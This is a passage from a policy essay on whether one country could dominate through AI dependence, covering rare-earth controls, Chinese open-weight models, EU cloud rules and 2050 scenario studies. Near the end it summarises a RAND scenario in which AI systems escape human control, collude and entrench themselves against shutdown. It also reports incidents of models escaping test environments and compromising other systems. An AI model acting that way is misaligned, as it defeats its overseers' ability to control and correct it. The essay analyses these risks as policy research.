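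This is strong evidence of counter-leverage, because Washington gave up a specific measure to keep its supplies. China also kept its April licensing system. After Trump and Xi met again in May 2026, the White House dropped its earlier wording that China would "effectively eliminate" the controls, according to Benchmark Minerals' *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*.

The Busan truce did not restore supplies evenly. Evenett compared Chinese exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same six months in each of the four previous years. Worldwide, magnet exports were about a quarter above the average for those earlier periods. Japan received 50 per cent more than its average and the European Union received its largest volume in four years, while the United States received 9 per cent less than its average. Trade figures do not show how much buyers asked for, so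 weaker American demand may explain the decline. But CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that China sent the United States only 17 tons of yttrium in the eight months after the controls began, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before. Aerospace companies have had to ration yttrium, which is used in coatings that keep jet engines from melting.

So China reduced supplies to one country while keeping others well stocked. The US government could not do this when it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's models in June 2026. CSIS says China also used rare earths against Japan in 2026 over Japan's support for Taiwan, but Evenett's figures, which run to April, show no general cut-off.

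CSIS argues that the controls have backfired by driving customers to look for other suppliers. By its count, the US government has committed over $7.3 billion to new mines, refineries and magnet factories. The Pentagon became the largest shareholder in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, so that cheap Chinese supplies could not put it out of business. Even so, the United States produced only a third of the rare earth compounds and metals it used in 2025, and nearly half still came from China. CSIS expects the new projects to meet much of the American military's needs by the end of the decade, but is less sure they will meet those of civilian industry.

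Japan's experience suggests that replacing China as a supplier takes even longer. China restricted supplies to Japan in 2010, and Japan soon put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. In May 2025, almost 15 years after the restrictions, Lynas became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide.

China is also trying to slow the suppliers that could replace it. On 22 June 2026 it added two American companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, to its export blacklist, according to FDD's *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026). It has extended the suspension of the October rules only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A similar pause on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States ends on 27 January, according to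 Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). These short extensions let Beijing keep renewing the threat without carrying it out. Singapore's RSIS, in *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), attributes this caution partly to the risk that harsher measures would drive buyers away.

UTS (2025) argues that China's chokepoints, which rest on dirty industrial processes, will last longer than American ones, which rest on high technology. Fishman thinks the opposite. So far both kinds of chokepoint have been slow to replace. China's hold over rare earths has not protected it from new chip controls, since the American rule on the remote use of AI chips took effect ten days after Beijing extended its pause. China's leverage also does little to protect other countries, because Beijing has no obvious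 reason to use it when Washington threatens a Kenyan ministry or a Brazilian bank.

### China's rival models

China matters to those countries mainly as another supplier, though it cannot yet supply the whole AI stack. Duffy notes that by 2024 it had spent more than $150 billion trying to make its own semiconductors, with incomplete results. Huawei has too few AI chips to sell abroad, and Chinese cloud companies have little AI computing power to rent to foreigners. Models are easier to export, since a developer can publish one without giving up any chips.

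Wang estimates that Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, but the gap varies with the task. In July 2026 British and American government researchers tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting 41 recent flaws in a web browser's code, up from 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. The most capable closed models gained full control in about 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. It fully breached a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The researchers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results from them.

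Those results are already out of date. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and it scored 81 per cent on a hacking test on which its predecessor scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It would have scored 90.5 per cent if Moonshot had not removed material about cyberattacks from its training. A government that rejected Chinese models because of the July tests would need to reassess them, although the higher score does not show that the gap with closed models has disappeared, because those have also improved since July.

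Many developers outside China already use Chinese models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, found that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one copy can serve one student or a million customers. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built a new model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, after using models from Google and Meta for earlier versions.

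Open-weight models are also popular in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey from a lobby group that supports open models. Nearly half of the responding start-ups from Y Combinator, an American investment programme, ran most of their AI work on such models. Most of those companies used their own hardware or American hosting companies, so they still depended on American infrastructure, though not on OpenAI or Anthropic.

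No government can recall a model after its developer has published the weights, because they are an ordinary computer file that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one cheap hard drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it without asking Moonshot or the Chinese or US government.

Running the model is much harder than storing it. The chips have to hold the parameters in their own fast memory, so loading Kimi K3 takes at least eight chips, even with 192 gigabytes on each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, which lets the model answer many people quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. At that price, 64 chips would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million, which a large hospital group could afford. A country that needed a thousand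 such sets would spend $2 billion to $3 billion, probably on American-designed chips.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own chips depends on future chip deliveries rather than on a service that someone else keeps running. This is an improvement, because the chips it already owns keep working after a cut-off.

Governments can still make open-weight models harder to use. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict access to Chinese ones, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a joint defence of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, argued the opposite in Washington that week. China could also stop its companies from publishing their next models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run them, because a website that distributes a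 model can withdraw it.

### Europe's proposed cloud law

European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29 per cent in 2017 to about 15 per cent in 2022, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US government's order to Anthropic. The act was still a proposal when the European Parliament's research service updated *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) on 18 November. The Parliament and member states must agree on a text before it can become law.

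The proposal sets four levels of protection for cloud services that public bodies buy:

| Level | Main requirement | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too, and safeguards against foreign access, sanctions and trade controls | Possibly, through a separate European operation |
| 3 | EU ownership and control | Only if the Commission makes an exception for the United States |
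| 4 | EU ownership and control, including control over the software | No |

Nearly every provider that serves the public sector would have to meet level 1. Public bodies in fields such as energy, health care and defence might have to require a higher level after a risk assessment. The exception at level 3 applies only to countries that cannot force cloud companies to disrupt a service. The United States seems unlikely to qualify, since in 2024 it made its cloud companies drop all their Russian clients.

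However, few services would reach that level. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the Commission expects most public services to need only levels 1 and 2. Irion (2026) concludes in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. About 70 per cent of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, American hyperscalers could still offer "sovereign cloud" services at level 2, and the assessment does not cover hardware. When a public body compares bids, a preference for European technology would probably count for at most 15 points out of 120.

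Others think the proposal goes too far. Peters (2026), in *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*, cites a study that puts the cost at six times the Commission's estimate. Peters writes for CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, which would lose business under stricter rules. Connect Europe, which represents European telecoms companies, likes the proposal but urges caution in applying mandatory rules to private operators of critical services, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. Members of the European Parliament want the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

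The act would also make data centres easier to build, with permits granted within 12 months in special zones. The EU hopes to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, while the world's AI computing power has recently more than tripled every year. Part of that global growth comes from better chips, however, which Europe could buy too.

### What national programmes can achieve

Most national AI programmes still depend on American companies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which about 70 per cent of the projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put $148 billion into AI since early 2024 but still needs American chips. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, fewer in total than SpaceX already has at Colossus 2. Britain's Isambard-AI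 supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models uses 25 to 35 times as much.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a frontier laboratory cannot realistically train models at the leaders' pace. They recommend that these countries protect themselves by negotiating guarantees of access with Washington, running models for their most sensitive work on machines they control, and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. They also recommend sharing large computers with neighbours, training specialists and maintaining ordinary cyber security.

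Much of this is affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that computers to run models for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and testing models and training staff would cost tens of millions a year. They also advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to practise switching to the fallback. If its main supplier cut it off, a hospital that followed this advice would get worse answers but would keep its triage software running.

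Guarantees of access are the least reliable protection, because a later US president could break them. They might still make a sudden cut-off less likely if they required Washington to consult allies first and publish its reasons.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies. They consider control of the full AI stack "structurally infeasible" for almost any country, because a few places dominate different layers. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others, finds more suppliers and insists on being able to move its data and software. They also warn that sovereign AI projects may leave governments with expensive computers that few people use. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both institutions and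 would benefit if governments gave up on independence, though the institutions say donors did not influence the findings.

Their argument also counts against the single-superpower scenario. If almost no country can control every layer, the United States probably cannot either. Tanner and colleagues rank it among the leaders in every layer except physical inputs, such as minerals and energy, and rank China among the leaders in every layer.

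### Trust as the basis of American leverage

Duffy argues that the United States weakens its digital power by using it. Foreign customers chose American cloud companies partly because they expected the courts to protect them and the government not to interfere. Each time the United States cuts off service, or even makes erratic threats to do so, those advantages look less certain. A European minister told Duffy that dependence on American companies had always seemed a risk, but "We never thought the United States would be a threat".

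Those customers fear what happened to Russia when it lost Western technology. Russian organisations assembled a patchwork of domestic software and improvised repairs, often without important updates. Duffy reports that Russia needed 30,000 new racks of data-centre equipment a year but expected to add only 4,600 in 2025. In July 2025 hackers exploited weaknesses in this patchwork at the airline Aeroflot, which had to cancel dozens of flights. Duffy thinks the sanctions on Russia had legitimacy because allies shared their aims, but that allies would see similar pressure on themselves very differently.

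Satellite navigation is an example of states building alternatives to infrastructure that another state controls. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although Washington had never cut off Europe. But Europe's Galileo did not start service until 2016, and China's BeiDou did not cover the whole world until 2020.

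Loss of trust usually makes countries reduce their dependence without ending it. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) describe this choice with a simple model in which a country sets its openness to foreign technology between 0 (complete isolation) and 1. The benefits of openness level off as it rises, while the risks grow in proportion. The best level is b/r − 1/k, where b is the weight the country gives the benefits, r is the perceived risk and k determines how quickly the benefits level off. With invented values of 0.5 for b, 0.6 for r and 4 for k, the country would choose 0.58. If a cut-off in another country doubled the perceived risk, it would choose 0.17. It would choose isolation only if the risk more than tripled.

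Real customers react more slowly than those in the model, which leaves out the cost of moving. In March 2025 the Dutch parliament passed eight motions to reduce reliance on American technology, including one for a national cloud platform. Duffy describes similar efforts in India and Africa but expects most countries to end up with a mixture of local and foreign services. American companies could then keep most of their customers even if the US government lost much of its leverage. For example, a bank that moved only its ledger to a local provider would remain a large customer of Amazon, but it could keep taking payments if Amazon had to stop serving it.

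### Electricity, debt and investors

To keep its lead, the United States also has to keep building data centres at home. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, much of it for chips that newer ones soon surpass. At the rate of loss Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy calculated for a smaller site, waiting a year for electricity would cost such a centre more than $5 billion. Companies can avoid some delays by generating their own power, but they also need local consent. In an American survey that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, opposition to nearby data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months. Companies can build in the Gulf instead, but another government would then have authority over the site.

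Skilled people may also become scarcer in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, most sharply in 2025. The country still has many of the best researchers, but it can no longer count on as many new arrivals.

Debt is a newer problem. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, nearly half of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies expected to spend on computing clusters that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share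 prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls.

Financing becomes circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI laboratory, the laboratory spends the money on cloud services, and the cloud company uses it to buy more of the chip maker's products. All three report higher sales. If the laboratory's customers spend less than expected, all three lose income, and lenders may demand higher interest from the whole industry.

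A crash would not necessarily end the American lead. After the internet bubble burst in 2000, Amazon and Google survived and later dominated their markets, partly by using cheap fibre-optic cables that failed companies had laid. AI chips lose their value much faster than cables, so a long pause in investment would do more damage this time. But a crash would also hurt the Taiwanese and South Korean companies that supply the chips, and it would not give Europe a frontier laboratory. China would probably gain most, provided its government kept paying for chips and data centres while American investors held back.

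Investors also make it riskier for Washington to use its leverage. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and need that revenue to justify their borrowing. Cutting off a large group of foreign customers could raise these companies' borrowing costs just when they need to pay for the next generation of chips.

### Whether substitutes arrive before the frontier moves on

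A substitute is useful only if it arrives before the customer suffers serious damage and is still good enough by then. The times below are rough estimates based on the cases above and on how long customers take to change cloud providers.

| Substitute | Likely time needed |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model, for a customer that already has chips | Days to switch, then weeks or months of testing |
| Chips to run open-weight models for a whole country | Months to years, if a supplier will sell them |
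| A different cloud provider | Nine months to several years |
| Rare earths and magnets from outside China | Until about 2030 for the American military, longer for industry |
| Lithography machines to rival ASML's best | Probably until the 2030s |

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research suggesting that the computing power needed to match a given model halves about every eight months. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train today, matching it in two years would cost about $125 million at that rate. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a faster rate, about sixfold a year, which would lower the cost to about $28 million. But if the cost of frontier models kept growing at its long-run average of 2.4 times a year, the leaders would by then be spending nearly $6 billion on their newest model.

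A country can nearly always afford an older AI model, and for many services that is enough. A model that ranks emergency patients well in 2026 will still rank them well in 2028, as long as the hospital keeps it up to date with new treatments. Once a substitute for an American model can do such a task well enough, it doesn't have to match later American models, and American leverage fades.

In work against an opponent, a trailing AI capability may not be enough, because the opponent improves too. A bank that detects fraud with last year's model may face criminals using this year's. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore describe a trailing capability as "a floor, not parity". American leverage over these tasks could last as long as the United States keeps its lead, even if that lead never exceeds nine months.

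Faster progress would put followers further behind for each month of delay. If American models came to improve as much in three months as they now do in nine, a rival nine months behind would be three times as far behind in capability. AI could also help the followers design chips and write software, but they would need computing power to run the AI. A country that already owned enough chips could switch to an open-weight model within weeks of a cut-off. A country that had waited to buy chips would have to compete with many others for them, and most of the sellers must obey the US government.

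## How published scenarios treat a single leader, and what 2050 would require

The American think tanks RAND and the Carnegie Endowment have each published a scenario in which the United States controls who may use the best AI. Neither has a date. Two other recent sets of scenarios run to 2050, but no single country dominates in any of them.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) for RAND, describes eight futures that could follow AGI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026), describes four worlds that middle powers may face. *Global Power Shifts*, by the African Futures and Innovation programme at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, contains forecasts to 2050. In *Beyond Tomorrow*, written for the consultancy BCG, Lang, Iny and colleagues (2026)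 imagine four versions of 2050.

| Scenario set | Method | Horizon | Futures with one dominant country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Published research and 26 interviews | After AGI, no date | Two of eight, one American and one Chinese |
| Winter-Levy | Two variables, each high or low | No date | One of four, American |
| African Futures and Innovation | Computer model of 188 countries | 2050 | None |
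| Lang and colleagues | Trends, interviews and 20 measures | 2050 | None |

Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, so two out of eight in the last column does not mean a 25 per cent chance. They argue that governments should prepare even for unlikely events if the consequences would be extreme.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues sort their scenarios by how many actors can build AGI and by whether the United States, its adversaries or neither gains power. High costs and export controls keep the number of actors small, while cheap training methods or stolen weights increase it. Development may also stop before anyone reaches AGI.

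| Who gains power | Several actors race to build AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The New '90s recalls the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no equal. In this scenario, AI is much better at finding flaws in software than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of AI development to stop the technology from spreading. American companies work closely with the government and fill huge data centres with advanced chips. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. The United States decides who gets access and how much others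 share in the benefits.

For this to happen, the United States must rely far less on other countries for chips and memory. AGI must also do what its developers intend and leave the government's legitimacy intact. Elsewhere in the report, Pavel and colleagues admit that leading may not matter much, because a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits.

Foreign dependence on platforms plays a larger part in the Chinese version, Authoritarian Advantage. China gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared computing power, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States at home. In Cold War 2, both countries try to lock others into their own AGI and neither wins, so this kind of dependence can also produce two rival blocs instead of a single dominant power.

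In two of the futures, no state is in charge. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and political radicals all get it. Governments exhaust themselves responding to repeated disruptions. In The AGI Coup, a few companies build AI systems that escape human control and work together to run much of the world for their own ends.

Mushroom Cloud Computing warns of what a clear lead might provoke. In this scenario, China fears that it will fall behind for good and takes drastic action, perhaps by threatening to seize Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare China's motives with Japan's reasons for attacking Pearl Harbor. They note that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and is deeply integrated into the world economy, which might restrain it.

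All eight futures assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. Most of the people interviewed were AI experts, so the futures may give too much weight to technology and too little to politics. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* covers a wider range, with five scenarios that run from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress and investment) to an intelligence explosion.

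### Carnegie's four worlds and the frontier premium

Winter-Levy argues that middle powers should base their choices on how fast the best AI improves and on the size of the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. The names of the other three suggest where they belong:

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
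|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds AI that others cannot easily copy. Huge amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, so poorer laboratories cannot keep up. The leaders also prevent distillation and keep their methods and data secret. Export controls help the United States stay ahead in chips, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly.

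The US government then has the means and a motive to restrict access. As models become far better at hacking and military work, security agencies press for tighter limits. Allied governments may negotiate access for their own agencies, but the public gets only weaker models. Winter-Levy sees the restrictions of June 2026 as the beginnings of such a system.

In this world, unlike the single-superpower scenario, the United States withholds its best AI instead of selling it widely, so foreign hospitals and banks never come to rely on it. Washington's power comes mostly from offering access, as it did with chips for the Emirates, and much less from threatening to switch off a service. Winter-Levy advises middle powers to find something in the AI supply chain that the United States needs from them, and each country that succeeds reduces American control.

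In Transform or Die, nearly everyone can presumably get powerful AI, and the countries that reorganise their economies fastest do best. A supplier would have little leverage if it threatened to withdraw its model, because customers could use another one. In Adopt for Advantage, countries that use AI well probably benefit, much as Ding argues they did with earlier technologies, but moving slowly is less dangerous than in Transform or Die. In Tiered Access, the leader could offer different countries different levels of service, and slow progress would give excluded countries more time to catch up.

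Some of the four worlds are more likely than others because the two variables are linked. Winter-Levy notes that if progress depends on ever more compute, it may both be fast and favour the leading country. The world could also move from one combination to another.

The premium also varies by task. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that a country identify which uses need the best AI and for which a "good enough" model would suffice. The United States could therefore have great leverage over another country's security services but very little over its hospitals.

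### Forecasts for 2050

African Futures and Innovation bases its four futures on how connected the world is and how far governments pursue sustainability. AI is not one of the variables that separate them. The programme then compares American and Chinese power with three indices from the University of Denver:

| Index | What it measures | When China passes the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Global Power Index | Broad national strength, including people, technology, money and arms | Between 2035 and 2040 |
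| Diplomacy, Military, Economy | Embassies, military spending, nuclear weapons, trade and wealth | Not before 2050 |
| Formal Bilateral Influence Capacity | Ties between pairs of countries, and how far one depends on the other | Not before 2050, though the American lead shrinks |

In all four futures, the United States and China remain far ahead of everyone else. India could tip the balance between them, and so could the European Union if its members acted together.

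The influence index comes closest to measuring dependence, but changes in trade and foreign aid drive most of its forecasts. African Futures and Innovation acknowledges that broad measures miss dependence on critical components that make up a small amount of trade. AI chips are one such component. These forecasts are therefore good evidence that two large powers will persist, but weak evidence about whether one could control a chokepoint.

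African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* gives a business-as-usual forecast in which China's economy is 22 per cent larger than America's in 2050, at market exchange rates. In the programme's worst future, a world of repeated wars, China's economy is 60 per cent larger. AI eventually fights those wars, but the programme does not attribute the larger gap to AI. The American economy does badly in that future mainly because the country restricts immigration and its population shrinks early. Neither article gives figures for faster or slower AI progress, and the programme admits that its work has underestimated how quickly AI would advance.

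Other forecasters expect the United States to stay ahead. Capital Economics, a research firm, forecast in 2024 that the American economy would still be the largest in 2050 and that China would barely have gained ground. In a more recent outlook, the firm again expects China not to overtake the United States, partly because it thinks AI will raise productivity more in America than in other advanced economies.

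Lang and colleagues also leave North America ahead of China in all four of their scenarios:

| BCG scenario | North America's share of world GDP | China's share | Who holds most power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 27% | 19% | |
| AI Abundance | 27% | 22% | Countries with the most compute, under a global regulator |
| Battling Blocs | 26% | 21% | Several rival blocs |
| Climate Coalition | 23% | 19% | A group of industrial countries |
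| Digital Darwinism | 29% | 24% | Technology companies and the regions that host them |

North America's share never exceeds 29 per cent, far below the half that Davidson thinks a country needs before it can outgrow everyone else.

In the AI Abundance scenario, cyberattacks disable hospitals and power grids in the early 2030s. A treaty in 2035 opens the largest models to inspection, and cheap AI spreads to poorer countries. In the Battling Blocs scenario, trade falls from 57 to 35 per cent of world GDP, and military spending nearly triples as a share of GDP. Each bloc has its own companies, which governments direct closely.

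Digital Darwinism most resembles the single-superpower scenario, because in it regions with a lot of compute are "extracting rents and resources from weaker economies". But it has several such regions, and their companies have gained power at the expense of governments.

BCG's scenarios have no single winner partly because Lang and colleagues leave out self-improving AI that exceeds human ability, as well as robots and AI agents that replace most human labour. They treat both as unlikely shocks outside their plausible range. Pavel and colleagues assume from the start that something like this will happen. African Futures and Innovation considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, increasingly plausible and cites a forecast that it could begin in 2027. If that forecast is even roughly right, BCG has excluded the developments most likely to produce a single leader.

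### Five conditions for a single leader

The claims that dependence will be deep, that the leading state can use it and that its lead will last can be divided into five conditions:

1. The best AI stays far more useful than the alternatives for years.
2. One country holds that lead.
3. Other countries have no adequate substitute.
4. The leading state can direct its companies.
5. The arrangement lasts until 2050.

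How far ahead a single leader must be is a matter of judgement. African Futures and Innovation puts the American lead over China at seven months and calls this parity. The New '90s requires a lead of more than a year, plus a further delay of years before others can use what they have built.

Experts disagree sharply about how many actors will be able to build frontier models. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 46 per cent of more than 350 respondents expected two or three such actors in 2035, while 54 per cent expected dozens. Only 10 per cent gave an answer near the middle. Two or three actors could all be American companies or could be spread across rival countries, so the first group was not necessarily predicting a single superpower. More than 60 per cent of respondents thought a government takeover of a leading laboratory would concentrate these capabilities, and more than 65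 per cent thought a major open-source release would spread them.

Even if one country's AI is far ahead, older or open-weight models are good enough for many services. For the single-superpower scenario to hold, those models would have to be inadequate for services that countries cannot do without.

State control over companies is also uncertain. The political commentator Lindsay Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. In The New '90s the government and companies work as partners, while in Digital Darwinism the companies have more power than the government. A long campaign of pressure would probably need a partnership like the one in The New '90s, because the government can more easily order a company to stop a service than direct what the company builds and sells.

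If each of the five conditions had a 70 per cent chance and none affected the others, the chance of all five would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is only an illustration, and no evidence supports it. The total also depends on how finely one divides the scenario. Three claims at 70 per cent each give 34 per cent, so someone who splits them into five should usually give each smaller claim a higher chance.

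The conditions are linked, which can make the chance of meeting all five much higher. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI progress will depend on enormous amounts of compute, and that each condition would then have a 90 per cent chance of being met. If methods that need much less compute work instead, each has a 40 per cent chance. Each condition still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is about 36 per cent, twice what it would be if they were independent, because the same cause makes them succeed or fail together.

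Other links between the conditions lower the combined chance. A state that orders its companies to cut off customers gives those customers a reason to find substitutes. If the first four conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance, but meeting them left only a 40 per cent chance that the arrangement would last, the combined chance would be about 10 per cent. In principle, five conditions at 70 per cent each could have a combined chance anywhere from zero to 70 per cent, so estimating how they affect one another matters as much as estimating each one.

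### Whether anyone can forecast AI in 2050

The year 2050 is as far from 2026 as 2002 is. In 2002, Amazon did not yet rent out computing power, the iPhone did not exist and China's economy was about the size of France's. AI has changed even faster. In 2010, according to African Futures and Innovation, it could reliably recognise a picture of a cat only under controlled conditions. In April 2026, Ukrainian officials announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to an assault by ground robots and drones, without Ukrainian infantry.

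Extending current trends to 2050 gives absurd results. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing about 3.3-fold a year, Emberson's estimate for recent years, it would be nearly three trillion times as large in 24 years. Growth will have to slow long before then, but nobody knows when, or who will be ahead when it does. The Council on Foreign Relations' respondents had little confidence in their forecasts even for 2035.

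Forecasts are more reliable for slow changes than for fast ones. Most of the people who will be working in 2050 are already alive, and power grids, mines and chip factories take years to build. A forecast of the population in 2050 is therefore far more useful than one of which company will have the best model.

Persistence is also a demanding condition over such a long period. For a lead to have a 70 per cent chance of lasting 24 years, its chance of ending in any one year must be only about 1.5 per cent. If that yearly chance were 5 per cent, the lead would have a 29 per cent chance of lasting until 2050. If the other four conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of the whole scenario would fall from 17 to 7 per cent.

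But the yearly risk might not stay constant. A country with a large enough lead might use it to stop rivals from getting chips or to speed up its own growth, so that each year in the lead would make it less likely to lose that lead the next year. In that case, the next five or ten years would matter much more than anything specific to 2050. A lead that depended on having models a few months ahead of rivals' would still be at risk with every new release.

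### Whether the leading state would control its own AI

A state can use AI to dominate others only if the AI does what the state wants. In The New '90s, Pavel and colleagues assume that developers have achieved this. The AGI Coup likewise puts a few rich companies far ahead of everyone else, but their safeguards fail.

The failure happens in stages. Companies use AI to speed up AI research, and armed forces give it increasingly critical tasks. Anyone who proceeds more carefully falls behind. People start accepting the systems' decisions without checking them, especially when time is short or the answer is hard to verify. Developers use AI to supervise more advanced AI, so mistakes can build up from one generation to the next. Eventually the systems work together, and society relies on them too heavily to switch them off.

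Some evidence supports parts of this account. Pavel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems learned goals their developers had not intended, and early research suggesting that language models can collude. They offer much less support for the final step, in which AI systems overthrow governments, and do not try to explain how it would happen. African Futures and Innovation reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments and compromised other systems. These incidents show that even the leading developers do not always keep control, though they were nothing like a coup.

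Concentration makes this problem worse. If hospitals, banks and armies in fifty countries ran on one family of models, a dangerous fault would affect all of them at once. In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off its newest models within hours because customers had used them for only three days. If people had depended on a system for twenty years, switching it off when it misbehaved could do as much harm at home as leaving it running.

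The scenario could fail even if the leading government never completely lost control of its AI. If it could not trust its most powerful models, it might refuse to release them to anyone, including its own companies. Foreign hospitals and banks would then keep using older models, which rivals could copy, and the leader's best AI would give it little power over those institutions.
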